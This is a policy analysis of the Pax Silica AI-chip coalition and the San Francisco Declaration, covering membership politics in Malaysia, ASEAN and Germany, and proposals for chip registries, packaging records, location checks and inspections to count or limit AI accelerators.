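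### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE, all of which had joined Pax Silica by February. Tulsa Today, a local news site, reproduced the State Department's announcement and the full text. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, which the US government now prefers, and includes a footnote for members that still use "AI".

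The signatories agree that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection. They define sensitive technologies as goods, software, knowledge and production methods that are essential to AI supply chains and could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage if stolen or illicitly transferred. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy, communications and the digital platforms that manage them.

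These definitions are broad enough to cover a Zeiss mirror, an Arm design or a server passing through Singapore. But the declaration doesn't list any goods or forbidden buyers, and it sets no deadline for action. Members promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. The text may still help later negotiations, because the members have already agreed on what counts as sensitive.

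The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The third and fifth groups are the most likely to negotiate common controls, while the first two are mainly about using AI and helping the industry grow. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. Their first results might therefore appear around May 2027.

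Of the leading six, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration. Any chip coalition would want the Netherlands for its lithography machines and Taiwan for its advanced factories, but neither signed. Even if the ten made the text binding, they could not decide among themselves where new EUV machines go, except by using American law against a Dutch company.

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews, a Turkish news site citing the *Financial Times*. Whether they did is unconfirmed, so a coalition planner should check the State Department's current list before counting them as signatories. The Commission's signature would add little direct control over exports, because EU member states issue the licences.

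### Malaysia and its neighbours

Malaysia had not joined Pax Silica as of 24 November 2026, according to HK01, a Hong Kong news site. In an interview that week, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the country was "open" to joining. CNA's *Malaysia’s Anwar says easier to deal with China than US* quotes him saying that China had never warned him against it. There is no evidence that China has blocked Malaysia's entry, though Anwar has reasons to play down any Chinese pressure, and Beijing's foreign ministry publicly opposes what it calls closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

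Anwar's condition is that Malaysia remain free to work with both sides. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would reject any terms that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from making chips there for their home markets, according to Malaysiakini's *Pelaburan cip bukan hak eksklusif AS, M'sia enggan sisih China*. The head of Malaysia's semiconductor association supported him, saying the position protected the country's autonomy in trade and investment (The Star's *Malaysia must stay neutral on chips issue* (2026)). Mainland China and Hong Kong are the second- and third-largest sources of foreign investment in Malaysia, after Singapore.

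Malaysia could probably sign the Pax Silica Declaration without giving any of this up, since the published commitments do not exclude Chinese companies. Its objection would matter if the group later adopted binding rules. A state willing to join now might then leave, or stay and block the rules.

Membership has also brought less protection from American controls than Malaysia might have hoped. On 16 November, the day after Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Rakyat Post, a Malaysian news site, reports that a week later the United States blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a cloud company that Singaporean police are investigating.

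Only two members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Singapore and the Philippines, have signed. The Philippines expects investment in return. In July President Ferdinand Marcos Jr promoted a planned Pax Silica industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. The country's dispute with China in the South China Sea gives it another reason to work closely with Washington.

Indonesia has large reserves of nickel and silica sand but has so far preferred separate arrangements with American partners. Vietnam, which packages chips for foreign companies, has long avoided alliances and may share Malaysia's concerns. Seven ASEAN states, Malaysia among them, have joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China leads. For many governments in the region, neutrality means taking part in initiatives from both sides, so a state's signature on an American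 text is weak evidence of whose export rules it would follow.

### Germany's six months outside

Germany joined Pax Silica about six and a half months after the first signatories. There is no sign that its absence interrupted supplies to ASML or changed who could buy ASML's machines. Zeiss kept expanding its Oberkochen plant, and its contract with ASML continued. The serious supply interruption in those months was in helium from Qatar, a member.

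Nor did joining bring German policy into line with Washington's. In November, five months after signing, Germany supported the Netherlands against the MATCH Act.

The Netherlands is hedging more openly. In early December, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten and French president Emmanuel Macron launched a coalition of eight companies, including ASML and Siemens, to make Europe less dependent on both China and the United States, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The plans include a chip design centre, possibly near ASML's headquarters.

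Six months without incident are only a limited test. No government tried to stop the supply of German optics, and ASML had contracts that would have protected it in most disputes. If Germany and the Netherlands had disagreed, membership might have given them a useful forum for resolving the dispute, though as EU members they already have several.

### Chokepoints, minerals, money or diplomacy

The State Department explains its choice of members in broad terms, describing Pax Silica as an effort to organise allied and trusted partners around computing power, silicon, critical minerals and energy, and to unite the countries that host the most advanced technology companies. It said at the launch that the group was not meant to isolate anyone.

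In an article for CEPA, Cytera complains that the criteria were unclear and favoured political alignment over technology. The order of accession partly supports him. If control of chokepoints had determined the order, the Netherlands and Taiwan should have been among the first to sign, ahead of Australia or Israel. But the United States had invited both to the December summit, the Netherlands as a participant and Taiwan as a guest, so their missing signatures are weak evidence of how much Washington valued their technology.

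India is the best evidence that diplomacy influenced admission. It was absent in December and signed ten weeks later, although its chip industry had hardly changed. Its relationship with Washington had changed by then, as the two governments had agreed on the framework of a trade deal earlier in February. The American ambassador had also pressed for a quick invitation. Hindustan Times points out that India still relies on tariffs, subsidies and import rules that fit poorly with the group's commitment to free markets. Washington evidently accepted that conflict to gain a large partner outside China.

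Minerals and money explain other members better. Australia mines lithium and rare earths. Qatar and the UAE can offer cheap energy for data centres and have large state investment funds. Qatar also has helium. Greece does not appear to hold a chokepoint in chipmaking today, but the Greek company Metlen plans to produce gallium, which comes almost entirely from China.

The American account is broad enough to fit all these cases, since almost any friendly state has some mineral, energy, port or technology company that an AI supply chain could use. That breadth is reasonable for a group that wants more sources of supply, because it loses little by admitting one state too many. But a coalition cannot learn from admission which states hold inputs it could not replace. CEPA's criticism of the selection is therefore fair, though a denial coalition would have far more reason to worry about it than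 a club for investment and trade.

### Why easy admission proves little

In a non-binding group, a mistake about membership does little harm to either side. Washington can admit a state it does not need because the new member gains no veto over American export rules, and the state can join without giving up Chinese customers. A binding coalition would have good reason to be more selective, because it would have to compensate some members for lost sales, wait for each member to change its law and deal with those that enforced the rules badly.

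In an invented example, a binding coalition would need half of the candidate states, and a non-binding group admits 90% of the needed states and 80% of the others. Knowing that the group admitted a state raises the chance that the state is needed from 50% to only 53%. If a stricter group admitted 90% of the needed states but only 20% of the others, knowing that it admitted a state would raise the chance to 82%.

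The earlier formula for the value of admission is reason for similar caution. Admitting Germany was worth a little under four days of output if membership reduced the three-year risk of a cut-off by one percentage point. If signing a declaration reduces the risk by only a tenth of a point, it is worth about nine hours of output. If it does not change German behaviour, it is worth nothing, however hard Zeiss's mirrors are to replace. A declaration requires so little that it may still be worth having, particularly if its working groups help officials share warnings about shortages.

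The 2023 understanding is better evidence about who a binding coalition needs, because Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales that their own companies wanted to make. It is a limited model, though, because the three governments chose one another to control a short list of machines, most of which came from a handful of companies, and within about a year the Americans wanted to add two more states. A new coalition would have to write its own list of goods before it could know whether it needed Germany, Singapore or Malaysia to sign.

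## Coalitions that count or limit AI chips

A coalition that denies chips to a rival mainly has to watch sales to that rival. A coalition that wants to count or limit AI chips also has to watch the chips its own members make and own. A state then matters because it can supply records, even if buyers could easily replace everything it makes.

### Why chips are easier to count than software

The best-known argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They think it is feasible because AI chips have four properties:

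- Large groups of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling.
- Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can shut others out. Anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and measure their speed.
- Few companies can make them. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below.

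The first property may weaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that each year, training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing as the year before. At that rate, a coalition that now needs to find clusters of 10,000 accelerators would need to find clusters of about 370 in three years. According to the draft's explanatory notes, intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 accelerators, but it is unclear whether they can locate one with 1,000. A coalition would therefore rely less on satellite images and more on production and sales records.

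### Registries and limits

Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry where makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed that the United States and its allies give each chip a unique number and track it from fabrication to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggested a new international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with audits and help for countries whose regulators are weak.

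The draft treaty goes furthest. Its parties would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would list serial numbers where available, update the list every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Monitoring of new chips would start at fabrication and cover high-bandwidth memory, packaging and testing. The treaty would limit the computing used to train a model, but not the total number of chips. According to the draft itself, neither the United States nor China was ready to agree to this in 2025.

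The United States already applies a narrower numerical limit. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps exports of certain AI chips to China at half of each product's sales to American users. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export. Officials can count all legal exports at the laboratory, so packaging records from Malaysia would add little to the count and would be more useful for finding chips that never reach the laboratory.

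### One accelerator's path through a registry

No complete registry of this kind exists. The path below combines the proposals with ordinary factory practice.

The foundry records the wafer's number and the position of each working chip on it. After the wafer is cut, the packager records which chips and memory stacks go into each package. At the final test, a machine reads an identity number stored in the processor, the company assigns a serial number, and the registry opens an entry for the finished accelerator. The server maker then adds the server's number, each seller reports the next buyer, and the data centre confirms arrival. The entry stays open until somebody certifies that the accelerator has been destroyed.

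The packager's record is the hardest to do without, because only it links a wafer in Taiwan to a serial number in a data centre.

A printed serial number is weak evidence that a server is genuine, because labels can be copied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the US smuggling case involving people from the server maker Super Micro, in which prosecutors allege that the smugglers prepared dummy servers with copied labels to show inspectors. A secret key inside each chip is harder to fake, because only a powered-on chip with the key can respond correctly to a random challenge.

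### When one packager does not report

In this example with invented numbers, a foundry makes 1,000 wafers with 60 processor chips on each, and 70% of the chips work. It sends the 42,000 working chips to two packagers, but only the first reports to the registry. Each accelerator needs two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and 90% of the packages work.

| | Reporting packager | Silent packager | Total |
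|---|---|---|---|
| Good chips received | 30,000 | 12,000 | 42,000 |
| Packages started | 15,000 | 6,000 | 21,000 |
| Working accelerators | 13,500 | 5,400 | 18,900 |
| Serial numbers in the registry | 13,500 | 0 | 13,500 |

The registry misses 5,400 of the 18,900 accelerators, or 29%. If the coalition had set a limit of 15,000, its records would show room for another 1,500 even though production was already 26% over the limit.

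Whether officials noticed the missing chips would depend on what the foundry reported. If it declared 42,000 good chips, they would see that the first packager had received only 30,000 and that 12,000 were missing. If it declared only the number of wafers, 1,000, they would have to guess what share of the chips worked. If they guessed 50%, they would expect 30,000 good chips and would not notice the shortage.

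### Whether a few foundries could supply all the records

A coalition might not need packagers' records if it watched the foundries and memory makers closely enough. *The Closing Window (2026)* argues that a narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to track and leaves fewer plants to monitor. In the example, the packager that does not report needs 48,000 memory stacks. Only three companies make nearly all of this memory, and their delivery records would point to a packager missing from the registry.

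This is a strong objection to admitting a state just for its packaging records, but foundries lose track of chips that another company packages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the agency that enforces American export controls, warns that a customer could order chips just below a legal limit and have another company combine them into a product above it. For instance, two chips with 20 billion transistors each make a package with 40 billion.

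In 2024 TSMC learned that a chip it had made was inside a Huawei accelerator, and it stopped supplying the Chinese designer that had ordered such chips. TSMC had not been able to tell from its production records where the chips would end up.

The American rule uses both kinds of records. Foundries must report quarterly on what they make for certain designers, because there are few foundries and they are well placed to check their customers. The rule also presumes that advanced processor chips need a licence unless the companies involved can show otherwise. One way to do so is to have an approved packager attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

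The first list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including KESM of Malaysia. Companies with a Chinese parent cannot join it, which rules out Tongfu, the majority owner of the plant in Penang that packages AMD's processors. A coalition would have to ask AMD or the Malaysian government for that plant's records.

The coalition could tell from memory records that someone had enough stacks for 6,000 accelerators, but not how many of those accelerators worked or who bought them. Records from the foundries and memory makers may be enough for a rough total, but the coalition also needs records from later in the supply chain to limit each owner.

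### Checking where a chip is

After a data centre installs a chip, a server at a known location can help check where the chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But it could be in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water, so the test is much better for ruling out China than for distinguishing Singapore from Malaysia.

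Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that owners could distort the timing with unusual network routes or take control of a server. The method also can't find chips that are switched off, such as those in a lorry or warehouse.

They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would catch large diversions more reliably than small ones. If 10% of a data centre's chips are missing, asking for 20 gives an 88% chance of choosing at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%, and inspectors would need to ask for about 230 chips to raise it to 90%.

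Nvidia has begun to require some location checks itself. On 30 November 2026 it said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies a chip's identity and location for American audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their chips' locations. A House committee approved it in March, but it had not become law by early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

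Even a perfect location record doesn't show who is using a chip. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate that rented foreign machines could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. To limit use as well as ownership, a coalition would need data centres to report their customers and the work they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that operators could probably falsify a simple log of that work.

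### What each second-tier holder could add

The proposals name stages of production and types of equipment, but seldom the second-tier states. Most of the roles below are therefore inferences.

| Holder | Possible contribution | Basis | Could companies provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Packaging and test records; checks on data centres | Proposed for these stages in general | Packaging records mostly; data-centre checks only in part |
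| Singapore | Memory-packaging records from 2027; checks on data centres | Proposed in general; Singapore has offered checks | Micron could report; checks need the government |
| Germany | Dates and numbers of EUV optics deliveries | Inference from proposals to track equipment | Yes, Zeiss or ASML |
| Austria, Switzerland | Sales of mask writers and valves that suggest an undeclared factory | Inference from a proposal to watch purchases of materials | Yes, if the companies agree |
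| Britain | Security features in Arm's designs; similar sales records for Edwards's pumps | Inference | Yes |
| Israel | Network hardware that checks locations or traffic | Inference | Yes, Nvidia |

Malaysia's packaging records would be of little use today because its plants package few accelerators. They would become more useful if Intel won large orders for its Penang plant. Information about data centres is more useful now. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

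Measuring a data center's power use is a simple way to check whether chips are missing. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips would draw up to about 13 megawatts. If the owner had shipped a third of them elsewhere, the rest would draw at most about 8.5 megawatts. Idle chips would also lower the reading, so a low one would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove smuggling.

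Deliveries of German optics would give the earliest warning of new production capacity, well over a year before a new line sells its first chips. But the Dutch company ASML buys all of these optics from Zeiss, so its own records contain nearly the same information. German reports would mainly help coalition members that distrusted the Dutch figures. Neither company's records show whether a new machine will make AI accelerators or phone chips.

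Arm's designs can include a protected area that keeps secret keys away from other software. Israeli teams design the Nvidia hardware that connects accelerators. Sastry and colleagues note that network traffic may help distinguish training a model from running one, so Nvidia's network cards could be a useful place to measure that traffic. Nvidia would decide whether to add this feature. The British and Israeli governments could help test it for weaknesses, but the coalition could get the feature without admitting either country.

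China makes its own accelerators, and no second-tier holder has records of how many. Sales of pumps, valves and mask tools might give a rough indication of new Chinese factories. The draft treaty deals with this by making China a founding member with a veto. A coalition without China could register the chips its members' companies make, but would have to estimate the rest.

### When reports or inspections can replace membership

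Company reports are enough if the coalition can punish companies for false reports and check the reports against someone else's records. Intel's and Micron's plants in Malaysia and Singapore meet both conditions, because the parent companies are American and the foundries or customers keep their own records. The United States already lets American companies report their shipments instead of getting licences under its November 2026 rule for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

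A local trader or data centre is a harder case, because it can file an honest report and sell the servers the next day. The coalition therefore needs a right to inspect, which a government can grant without joining the coalition. The draft treaty cites Taiwan as an example. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States.

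Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that his government could help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Megaspeed had already undergone an on-site check in June 2025. Seventeen months later the company was still under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, so one visit evidently did not settle the matter. A useful agreement would let inspectors visit repeatedly at short notice and give them the chips' serial numbers in advance.

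Reports and inspections are less likely to be enough if the coalition wants to limit the chips in the state itself. Malaysia might let foreign inspectors count its accelerators in return for reliable supplies, but it would hardly accept a limit that it had no say in setting. The draft treaty would also stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. If the owner of a plant in Penang refused to comply, the coalition would need the Malaysian government to close the plant.
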